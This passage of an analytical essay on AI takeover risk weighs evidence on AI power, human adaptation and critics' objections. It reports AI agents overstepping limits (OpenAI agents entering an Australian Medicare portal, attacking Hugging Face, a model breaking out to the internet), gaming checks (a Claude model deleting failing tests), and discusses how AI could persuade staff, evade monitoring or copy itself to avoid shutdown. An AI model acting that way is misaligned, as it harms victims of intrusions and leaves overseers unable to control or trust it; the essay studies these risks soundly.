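
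Some attackers have already used AI against real institutions. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after one such attack. These attacks faced real defenders, but the reports do not show how much the AI contributed and how much its users did.

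Defenders can use the same models, but they seem to benefit less from having the newest one. A British government case study, *When AI leaves the lab*, describes teams that used AI to look for weaknesses in government software. They got the best results by giving models narrow jobs in a structured process and leaving anything important to a human expert. With a good process, many models near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. On Zero Energy, by contrast, a newer model always succeeded where an older one always failed. Greater intelligence may therefore help a lot with one task and rather little with a closely related one.

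Controlling a network also gives an intruder access only to what its owners have connected to it, and a construction company probably hasn't connected its excavators.

### Influence over people

An AI that can't move an excavator might persuade a person to move it. The best evidence on how persuasive AI has become comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments involving almost 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral topic.

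To find strong human opponents for the AI, the researchers recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research each, and offered a bonus based on how well they did against the AI. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 came. Although these debaters could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, they still lost to it by 4.1 points.

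The advantage seems to come from how much the AI can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at a human pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

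People can change their opinion without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured whether they would donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a company that had raised money for this charity for seven years, and others talked to Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

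These effects faded. In follow-up surveys five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A second donation decision, about four and a half months after the first, showed no detectable effect of either the canvassers or the AI.

An AI that wanted to take control might have to persuade an engineer to leave a door unlocked, which is a much bigger request than asking a stranger to give away 20 pence. It would also have to reach people who had not agreed to a chat of about 14 minutes as part of a paid study. But it could make many attempts at once, and it would need only a few engineers to agree. The persuasion would not have to last if the engineer acted the same day.

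The result about typing speed also suggests a defense. If an AI persuades mainly by delivering a lot of information quickly, an organization can require its staff to take time to check the claims and ask a colleague before making important decisions. The experiment doesn't show how long that would work against a model whose short messages were also more persuasive than any debater's.

### Advice in a laboratory

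The strongest evidence of friction comes from manual work. AI models beat experts on many written tests of biology, including questions about laboratory procedures. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether beginners with such a model could carry out the procedures. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI models, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time, with certain safety filters switched off.

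The main tasks together made up a procedure for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI tended to get further through the steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit.

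Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the work by hand. The models also caused some of the failures, often recommending the wrong materials or genetic sequences, which would have caused trouble even for a skilled technician. A smarter model could correct those errors without being any better at explaining hand technique.

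The trial is therefore weaker evidence about the power assumption than it appears from the headline figures. It paired beginners with models from mid-2025, and later models are far more capable. An AI with money could also hire experienced technicians. But they would want to know what they were making, and the trial wasn't designed to study whether an AI could gain their trust.

### From more code to more software

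Software should be easier than biology, because nobody has to wait for cells to grow. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. It uses records of which AI tools each developer used, and when, to compare their commits (saved changes to a program) with those of similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work in conversation with the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

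According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, the same tools led to much smaller increases in projects (50%) and releases (30%), which are versions that a developer makes available for others to use. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found somewhat more new apps but no increase in total use.

They explain this by the human work that remains between the code and the release, and they estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean a fixed recipe, as with bicycle frames and wheels, where extra frames are useless without more wheels. A high elasticity would mean that one kind of effort can easily replace the other. A standard formula shows what 0.25 implies. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight (an assumption made here only for illustration), then

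output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI effort (*A*) and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. When *A* rises by 180%, to 2.8, output rises to 1.24. With unlimited AI effort, output would rise only to 1.26. Further growth would require more human effort, or AI that takes over the human part as well.

AI use has also increased more than output. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognize AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million commits. They estimate that AI writes 29% of the functions (small units of a program) that American developers produce in Python. Yet according to the summary published with their data (2026), this raised developers' quarterly output by only an estimated 3.6%. That is much lower than the figures from Demirer and colleagues, who measured the effect on people who adopted particular tools, including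 the newest agents.

Both studies concern AI that developers choose to use and whose work they usually check. People remain a bottleneck partly by choice, since releasing software without review is risky. An AI working for itself would not need to wait for a reviewer, and it would have no reason to seek downloads, which are limited by how much time people spend on their phones. The figures are better evidence about slower routes to power, in which AI gains influence by doing useful work. For now, the people who test, approve and buy that work limit how much influence it gains.

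### Chips, electricity and repair

The most basic form of the bottleneck objection is that AI runs on equipment that people operate. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* lists electricity, cooling, data centers, specialized chips, networks, technicians and supply chains, all of them scarce and often fragile. The essay argues that in most scenarios the machine stops if people interrupt the power or disconnect the network. It adds that a truly intelligent system would realize that destroying its own industrial support would be self-defeating.

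This is a good argument against an AI that attacks everybody tomorrow. But the items on the list differ in how soon their loss would affect the AI. A data center without electricity stops as soon as its batteries and generators run out, so the AI would need power station workers every day. If chip factories shut down, the data center may continue for years. If 5% of its chips fail each year and nobody replaces them, about 60% will still work after ten years.

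An AI can also depend on people without being under their control. Medieval peasants could have starved their kings by refusing to work, but they rarely managed to refuse together. The technicians who keep the data centers running have the same difficulty. They would have to know that something was wrong, agree on what to do, and accept losing their pay and whatever services the AI provided.

The Live Science essay describes influence as the most likely way for advanced AI to exert control. An AI that misleads people and redirects their work can keep its electricity on without robots. Its physical dependence on people would then protect them from extinction, but would not necessarily leave them in charge.

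Automation would weaken the protection, though not in proportion to the number of jobs automated. Suppose AI needs people for 100 different jobs, all essential. If robots take over 99, a strike in the last job can still stop everything. But only the workers in that job still have this leverage, and an AI might pay or deceive a few thousand people much more easily than several million. Once robots can do every job, including repairing other robots, the protection is gone.

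This objection shows that AI would need human cooperation until industry was largely automated. The scenario in *AI 2027* meets that condition, since its AI builds factories before it kills people. The question of how long the construction would take is the battery problem on a much larger scale, with mines, steel and chip factories instead of test cells.

### Animals, conquests and disease

Both sides also look for evidence in history, since no machine has tried to take over the world. Human control over other animals took numbers and accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence. For most of our species' 300,000 years or so, there were probably no more than a few million people, who lived by hunting and gathering. People began to farm about 12,000 years ago. Today there are more than eight billion of us, and we decide whether most large animals survive. As far as anyone knows, our brains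 have not improved noticeably since farming began, so a rise in intelligence can explain very little of that growth in power.

Intelligence was still necessary, since no other animal has accumulated knowledge on anything like this scale. But an AI would not have to repeat that slow accumulation, because it learns from what people have written and can copy itself in much less time than it takes to raise a child. It does not, however, inherit the roads, tools and institutions that are also part of human culture, because people own them.

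The conquests of the Americas are the favorite example of a small force defeating a large one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. The Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, but they had steel, horses, guns and some experience of earlier conquests. Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies who hated the Aztecs, and smallpox killed a large part of the capital's population, including its ruler, before the final siege. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war.

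These cases are very weak evidence that intelligence becomes power, because the two sides did not differ in intelligence. They do show that a few strangers can overthrow an empire by exploiting its divisions. An AI might not need much force of its own if it found people as divided as Cortés found the Mexicans.

Europeans also had ships and guns in Africa, and the Portuguese reached the West African coast in the 1440s. But in most of tropical Africa, Europeans held little more than coastal forts until the late nineteenth century. African states were often strong enough to keep them out, and malaria and yellow fever killed many newcomers. So it took about four centuries for a technological advantage to give Europeans control of the interior. We also hear less about expeditions that failed, so a list of famous conquests makes conquest look easier than it was.

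None of these cases separates intelligence from the other advantages. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between models of different generations given the same task, tools and starting position. Zero Energy provides this comparison, but only for one kind of power.

### Results that would move each side

A critic should become more worried if a model took over a range like Zero Energy from outside while a skilled security team was trying to stop it. If Hong and colleagues' trial were repeated with current models, and a third of the beginners with AI completed the tasks while hardly any of the others did, practical laboratory skill would no longer be much of a barrier. A critic should also worry more if software releases and use jumped as much as code has, because AI would then have taken over the human work in between. The physical objection would be much weaker if a data center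 and its power supply ran for a year without anyone touching them, even for repairs.

The case for the power assumption would weaken if several generations of models kept improving on written tests but did no better against live defenders or in laboratories. It would also weaken if AI continued to win small donations but failed to persuade people whenever they had something important to lose and a day to think about it. Finally, it would weaken if companies with the best AI gained no lasting advantage over companies with older models, since that would suggest that money, trust and legal standing matter more than the quality of the thinking.

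## Whether people will adapt in time

An AI able to take control can still fail if people correct or stop it first. The adaptation assumption is that they won't do this in time. Only this one of the four assumptions is mainly about people, and people have sometimes dealt well with dangers they created.

### What adapting requires

To adapt in time, people have to notice a problem, agree that it is serious, have a remedy, and apply it before the harm becomes permanent. They did this with the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy it. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed on a treaty to limit the gases two years later, and the layer is slowly recovering.

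People took much longer to stop using leaded gasoline. By 1924, workers who made the additive were dying of lead poisoning, but the manufacturers insisted that the fuel was safe for the public. The last country to sell it for ordinary cars stopped in 2021.

In both cases the delay did a lot of damage, but a late remedy still worked. The one-line argument predicts a harm with a deadline, which people can meet only if

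time to notice + time to agree + time to find a remedy + time to apply it < time until the harm is irreversible.

If these steps took 3, 12, 12 and 6 months, the total would be 33 months, so three years would be just enough time, but two would not. If somebody had developed the remedy in advance, the total would fall to 21 months, and two years would be enough.

### The checkpoints argument

Many people who are calm about AI expect plenty of chances to step in. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and reconstruct it from what critics have said in public. Pinker, for example, wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof Doomsday Computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve people for as long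 as it depended on them for energy and chips. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He thought they would then turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, though mainly because of misuse.)

In the reconstruction, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after its development had passed several distinct checkpoints.
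2. These include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and having the chance to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues mostly accept the first premise, since people who fear AI also believe in checkpoints, and a call for a pause is an attempt to use one. They object to the other two because most of the checkpoints on the list would not give people a real opportunity.

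Four of the five come after a superintelligence exists, and the paper finds none of these convincing. A superintelligence could earn money on the financial markets, persuade people to help it, and break into military networks, so it would not have to wait for anyone to give it resources or access. By the time people tried to shut it down, it might have copied itself elsewhere, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that turning it off would do serious damage.

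The remaining checkpoint is the decision not to build a dangerous system. Swoboda and colleagues consider this more promising, but it works only if people recognize the danger before they build the system and then cooperate to stop everyone from building it. They doubt that people will do either. New abilities have appeared in large models without warning, and the tools for looking inside a network can produce plausible but wrong explanations. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for a six-month pause in a 2023 open letter, no leading company joined.

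Even if all its premises are granted, the argument shows only that people *can* prevent the catastrophe. Its supporters need more than that, because the adaptation assumption is that people *won't*. A smoker can quit on any morning and still never do it. The argument does refute the claim that disaster is unavoidable, but the one-line argument doesn't depend on that claim.

Having several checkpoints may also add little protection over having one, because people might miss them all for the same reason, such as trust in a system that has always behaved well. Suppose there are five checkpoints, and people have an even chance of stopping a dangerous system at each. If the chances are independent, the system gets past all five only about 3% of the time. If the failures share a cause, the figure could be close to 50%.

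However, the paper too quickly dismisses the four later checkpoints on the grounds that a superintelligence is, by definition, better than people at planning and persuasion. Many dangerous systems will fall short of that definition, and control over money, weapons and power switches may work well against them.

How well adaptation works is partly up to us. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, argues that the odds in a conflict between AI and humanity are not fixed. An AI running in a small data center in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest. It becomes dangerous in a society where strangers can rent computers more or less anonymously and people deal with one another through screens. The essay finds plausible ways for an AI to do great harm even without advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or superhuman manipulation. But it suggests that making the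 world harder to attack may be easier than giving AI the right goals.

### How warnings go to waste

People who accept the adaptation assumption often expect warnings but think they will achieve little. Sabien worries that an AI may hide its bad aims, but a warning can also be missed because an AI's actions weren't monitored. METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The flaw matters even if no agent ever used it, because people outside the company know about its agents' conduct mainly from monitoring records. OpenAI says it has repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the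 repairs.

A warning that everyone can see may still have an innocent explanation. In the discussion under MIRI's essay *The Problem*, Yudkowsky complained that one of Anthropic's Claude models was deleting tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code. He asked where the worldwide halt was, since such failures were supposed to cause one. Most programmers would call the deletions a bug, and they might be right. But nearly every incident short of a disaster has a similar explanation, such as a badly configured test or a vague instruction. Someone who has correctly explained away nine incidents will be inclined to explain away the tenth.

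Finally, people may take a warning seriously and carry on because their competitors do. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that people could lose control of a superintelligence and that the industry would probably have to depart from its default path. Common Dreams reported that the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Opponents of a slowdown often argue that China would build the technology first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety startup, answers that China is worried about the same danger and that it is too early to give up on a treaty.

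People also disagree about what the danger is. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein responded that there is no risk of superintelligence arriving and that the threat comes from the people who control the software. A legislator who hears from both her and Wang can use their disagreement as an excuse to wait.

### What three more years would be worth

Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, objected to MIRI's claim that AI tends to surpass human ability almost as soon as it reaches it. He argued that if systems roughly as good as people at software engineering and research exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, then by the time the superhuman ones arrive, everyone will know that AI is a huge deal, and researchers will have been able to study misbehavior in systems they could still contain and use those systems for safety work. He thought a three-year window between the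 two would make a takeover about three times less likely.

Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%, which is high by ordinary standards. If a three-year window cut MIRI's estimate of 90% by two-thirds, the chance would still be 30%.

He supports the claim by distinguishing the level of ability at which AI systems begin to plot against people from the level at which they are able to win. He sees no strong reason why the two should lie close together. If the plotting starts much earlier, developers can observe it in systems too weak to succeed and test cures. If it starts much later, people will have the help of extremely capable systems that are not plotting. The worst case is that systems reach both levels at nearly the same time, and faster progress shortens the time between them. If the levels are three doublings of ability apart, people have a year between them when ability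 doubles every four months, but only three months when it doubles every month.

A MIRI employee who had worked on the essay replied that the people who plan to use such a window are too confident about what it will look like. Their hopes include a breakthrough in understanding the insides of networks, a last-minute pause, and AI systems that solve the problem for us. Each might work, but the employee expected them to fail together. With five plans that each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 67% if they are independent, but only 20% if they all succeed or fail together. The employee would rather try to bring about a long pause than improve the odds within a short window.

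Yudkowsky repeated MIRI's point that even slow progress leads to a first real test. He compared the situation to raising a dragon, which people can study safely only while it is too small to burn down their city. He supposed that 24 things change by the time it is big enough. Careful people might see early signs of twelve of them and imagine six more in advance, which leaves six surprises. He also doubted that even two thirds of the solutions found at the safe stage would still work at the dangerous one. If one failure is enough for disaster, 24 independent solutions that each have a 95% chance of working would prevent it only 29% of the time.

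Shlegeris answered that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody has tested it there. Anyone who predicts failure has to say which differences matter and why. He agreed that a system acting against its makers is a special case, because it may behave well until it can win.

I think he is right that a step isn't likely to fail just because it is untested, and Yudkowsky is right that more time doesn't remove the step. But more time can let people see some of the six surprises beforehand. The factor of three is Shlegeris's judgment of how much that helps, and nobody has data that could confirm it.

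We also don't know whether people will get three years. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog, estimates the time between AI that matches people generally and AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if given laboratories and factories. It gives a 25% chance that this will take less than two years, a 50% chance of less than ten, and a 75% chance of less than fifty. If we spread the probability between two and ten years evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chance of at least three years is about 69%. But an AI could be very dangerous well before it could do a century of research in a year, so the time people have to adapt may be shorter.

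AI would also keep improving during those years. The length of software tasks that leading models can complete has recently been doubling about every four months. At that rate, three years would bring nine doublings, a 512-fold increase. If leading models could complete 16-hour tasks at the start, by the end they could complete tasks that take a person about four years of full-time work. The models at the start and the end could hardly both be called near-human. A three-year window in Shlegeris's sense therefore requires progress to slow down, either by itself or because people slow it down.

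### Eighty-four days

The events of 2026 give some idea of how quickly people notice things. On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. With a doubling time of four months, or about 122 days, the length of task that AI can handle grows in 84 days by a factor of

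2^(84/122) ≈ 1.6.

Eighty-four days is very quick compared with the thirteen years between the first ozone warning and the treaty. But by the time the government could begin to respond to that agent, the best systems were probably much more capable. The comparison is rough, because an agent's danger doesn't grow in proportion to its time horizon.

The Medicare case was one of many. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began a broad review of what its models had been doing, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, as The Straits Times reports. That the company looked for other incidents and told the victims is some evidence that people will adapt. But it took an attack by hundreds of agents to prompt so broad a search, which is the more worrying point if people can't recover from the next serious incident.

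The existence of a fix does not guarantee that anyone will apply it. In October, OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a program that much of the web uses to compress data. The flaw could have let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February, but they did not know that it affected security and released no new version at the time. For months, the fix was public but most users did not have it, even though nobody was hiding anything and no company had a commercial reason to delay.

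### Cause and instance

People can respond to an AI incident by fixing what went wrong that time or by addressing what keeps causing such incidents. The causes include training that produces agents that ignore limits, and competition that leads companies to build stronger agents before they understand the ones they already have.

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. During that time, OpenAI cut off internet access from training and set teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI therefore did more than correct the original error, but none of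 these changes would make the next model less likely to look for a way out.

The pause weakens one of Swoboda and colleagues' reasons for pessimism. They inferred from the response to the 2023 letter that companies would not stop even when the stakes were high, but three years later a leading company did. However, it stopped alone and chose when to start again, and the pause lasted only eleven days, less than a tenth of a doubling time. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training in 2026. A pause of this kind addresses the cause only if the company uses it to change what training rewards.

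OpenAI also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This protected the public from any harm the model might have done among customers, but it did less about the danger that had caused most of the alarm, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation. A company can still use a shelved model in its own research. It can also go on to build a better one, and by December AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

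The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September covers internal controls and outside auditors. Auditors could help people notice problems earlier, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that decides an auditor is slowing it down can ignore the auditor's advice without legal penalty.

Binding laws have so far dealt mainly with disclosure. California's law on the largest AI models, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Both deadlines are much shorter than 84 days, but they apply only to incidents that meet the law's definition. California's definition focuses on severe cases, such as deaths or injuries, and may not cover an agent that gets into a government portal. New York's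 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so the deadline doesn't help if nobody is checking for incidents.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit the development of superintelligence, pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a new agency to oversee AI. This would address the cause directly, at least in the United States, and would use the one checkpoint that Swoboda and colleagues consider promising. Fithian's proposal to stop training new frontier models and negotiate a deal with China is meant to cover the rest of the world. Hinton has said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. If he is right, there isn't time for a debate as long as the one about ozone.

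Repairing single instances is still worthwhile. Every secure network and updated copy of Brotli makes the world a little harder for a hostile AI to exploit, whatever its goals and whoever built it. *Set Sail For Fail?* recommends this kind of resilience. But this resilience builds up slowly, and an attacker needs only a flaw that nobody has found yet.

### Whether AI can do the repairs

If AI improves too fast for people to keep up, AI might do some of the adapting. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, describes a hopeful scenario in which developers first build an AI that can replace human researchers and that they can reliably steer. This AI then solves the remaining problems for the more powerful systems that follow. The plan would shorten the search for a remedy, which may well take the longest of the four requirements.

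A participant in the discussion of *The Problem* gave about a 60% chance that AI systems will not scheme in most situations until somewhat after they have surpassed the best human experts at nearly everything. He guessed about a 35% chance that this holds and that people also have enough time and the systems do decent work on alignment.

OpenAI's breakout exercise is a small example of AI helping with safety, but the problem was an easy kind to give to an AI because people can check whether an agent that claims to have found a way out actually got out. They have no equally direct way to check a claim that a new system has good aims. If they rewarded an AI for repairs that make a system pass its safety tests, the AI would have the same incentive as the Claude model that deleted the tests its code had failed, and its repairs might only teach the system to recognize a test.

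AI that accelerates safety research will probably accelerate everything else too. The MIRI employee saw no reason to think that models would be more useful for safety than for capabilities. Suppose that, at the pace of human researchers, the safety problem would take ten years to solve and superintelligence would take three years to build. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, superintelligence still arrives first, in less than four months, while the safety work takes a year. If the companies instead direct most of their AI labor to safety, so that safety research goes ten times faster and capabilities research only twice as fast, the safety work is finished six months before superintelligence arrives. But a company that did this alone would fall behind its competitors.

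## Which premises critics actually reject

Yann LeCun rejects the conflict assumption. In the essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that AI never had to evolve, so it did not develop the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate one another. TVW's later report of LeCun's opinion did not show which premise of the one-line argument he denies. LeCun also doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, though he expects machines to get there eventually by other methods.

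### Ten critics and six premises

The table below sorts other critics' arguments in the same way. "Rejects" means the critic argues that the premise is false, and "doubts" means the critic gives reasons why it may be false or only partly true. "Accepts" includes granting a premise for the sake of argument. "Silent" means the critic takes no clear position in the works used for that row.

| Critic | AI will be smarter | People cannot steer it | Agency | Conflict | Power | Adaptation |
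|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | doubts | doubts | doubts | doubts | rejects | rejects |
| Pinker | doubts | doubts | silent | rejects | doubts | doubts |
| Ball | accepts | silent | silent | silent | rejects | rejects |
| Hanson | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts | silent |
| Drexler | accepts | doubts | rejects | doubts | doubts | silent |
| Bengio | accepts | accepts | doubts | accepts | accepts | silent |
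| Pope and Belrose | silent | rejects | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| Grace | accepts | doubts | doubts | doubts | doubts | doubts |
| Thorstad | silent | silent | silent | doubts | silent | silent |
| LeCun | doubts | silent | silent | rejects | silent | silent |

Some of these marks need explaining. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without technical breakthroughs, and they consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. But they rely largely on controls outside the system, such as monitoring and limited access, and do not claim that training can give a system the right aims. Pinker treats understanding what a speaker means as part of intelligence, which is a reason to doubt that a brilliant machine would misread its instructions. He gets "doubts" on adaptation because he has admitted he did not foresee how recklessly companies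 would behave.

Thorstad's row is nearly empty because his paper has a narrow target. *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to recent theorems about power-seeking, including the one by Turner and colleagues. If he is right, the conflict assumption loses one kind of support but could still be true.

Pope and Belrose are the only critics in the table who reject a stated premise but no unstated one. The critics in six other rows reject at least one unstated assumption, and those in the remaining three, Bengio, Grace and Thorstad, only express doubts. Nobody flatly rejects the premise that AI will be smarter than people. The conflict assumption draws the most opposition, with three critics rejecting it and four doubting it.

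So new evidence that AI is getting smarter will mostly fail to answer these critics, since Ball and Hanson can accept all of it. The critics also disagree with one another. Hanson accepts that machines will have the power Ball says they will lack, and Drexler rejects Hanson's assumption that they will be agents. Their objections can't simply be added together, because some depend on others being wrong.

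Bengio doubts that AI has to be agentic, but he still fears the conclusion. He thinks the agency assumption is true only because companies are choosing to build agents, and he wants them to choose differently.

The table probably understates how many people reject the first premise, because all ten people in it have argued about the subject in public and at some length. A researcher who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to write an essay on how it would behave.

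### Grace's outline

Grace is the only critic with a mark in every column and no rejection. Her list of gaps for AI Impacts starts from an outline of the longer argument that she had pieced together from reading and many conversations:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If such systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
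3. If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it from people, either quickly or by gradually gathering resources.

Grace's first step is the agency assumption. The second combines the premise that people cannot steer AI with the conflict assumption, since it depends both on how hard it is to give a system a chosen goal and on how harmful the other goals would be. The third covers power and, less directly, adaptation. Grace includes the premise that AI will be smarter than people only as an "if", so she grants it without defending it.

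Grace finds two gaps in the first step, four in the second and nine in the third. A sixteenth objection, the comparison with corporations, applies to the whole argument. Several gaps in the third step concern the size of the AI's advantage. The Manhattan Project, for example, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat smarter than any one person to outdo a whole society. Grace also notes that people have reason to prefer a less capable system they understand to a better one they cannot trust.

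For most gaps, she describes how the world might look if the gap mattered. In one such world, AI systems want power and are very persuasive, but they own nothing and cannot vote, and everybody knows they would use power for pointless ends. The main danger is that they will talk people into handing over power anyway.

The number of gaps in an argument is a poor measure of its weakness, because one good objection can defeat a step even if all the others fail. Grace does not claim to have found such an objection. She concludes that enough of the things she is uncertain about might turn out to be dangerous to make the risk a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

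### What a wider group of researchers believes

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed people who mostly had not written about the argument. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The rest included doctoral students and researchers from an AI safety fellowship. He received 111 responses, about 10%. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and fewer than a tenth were safety researchers.

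To find out what skeptics object to, Field transcribed 42 earlier interviews in which AI researchers responded to the standard arguments for concern. He used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, then turned the top nine into statements that respondents rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

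Three of the statements come close to denying a premise of the one-line argument. About 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, which denies that AI will soon be smarter than people. About 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, which denies the agency assumption. And 35% agreed that people can always turn an AI off if it behaves badly, which denies the adaptation assumption. This group therefore rejected a stated premise at least as often as an unstated one. Only 27% thought that existing methods could produce AGI. Field collected these answers before the rapid progress of 2026, so the share who consider AGI too distant to worry about may well have fallen.

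Field found that people who thought of AIs as tools also tended to think that AIs could be turned off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. He calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" perspective. People with the opposite perspective, "AI as an uncontrollable agent," tended to think that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

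The two groups are less distinct than a reader might expect from their names. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many respondents probably held some beliefs from each group. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field also asked how well people knew certain concepts. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (His abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low.) For scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 23% knew the concept at least fairly well, and 47% knew the alignment problem at least fairly well.

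Respondents who knew these concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. This may be true, but the survey cannot establish it, because people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, and the sample included safety researchers, who both knew the concepts and were worried. Some respondents may also have known an idea without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Even in their own field, 43% of the experts had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimization, a basic concept in machine learning theory.

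For a more direct test of the effect of reading, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved only slightly, and Field could not establish from the data that the passages had caused the change. However, a few minutes of reading is a weak treatment compared with the eight weeks that another study gave people.

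### Eight weeks of argument

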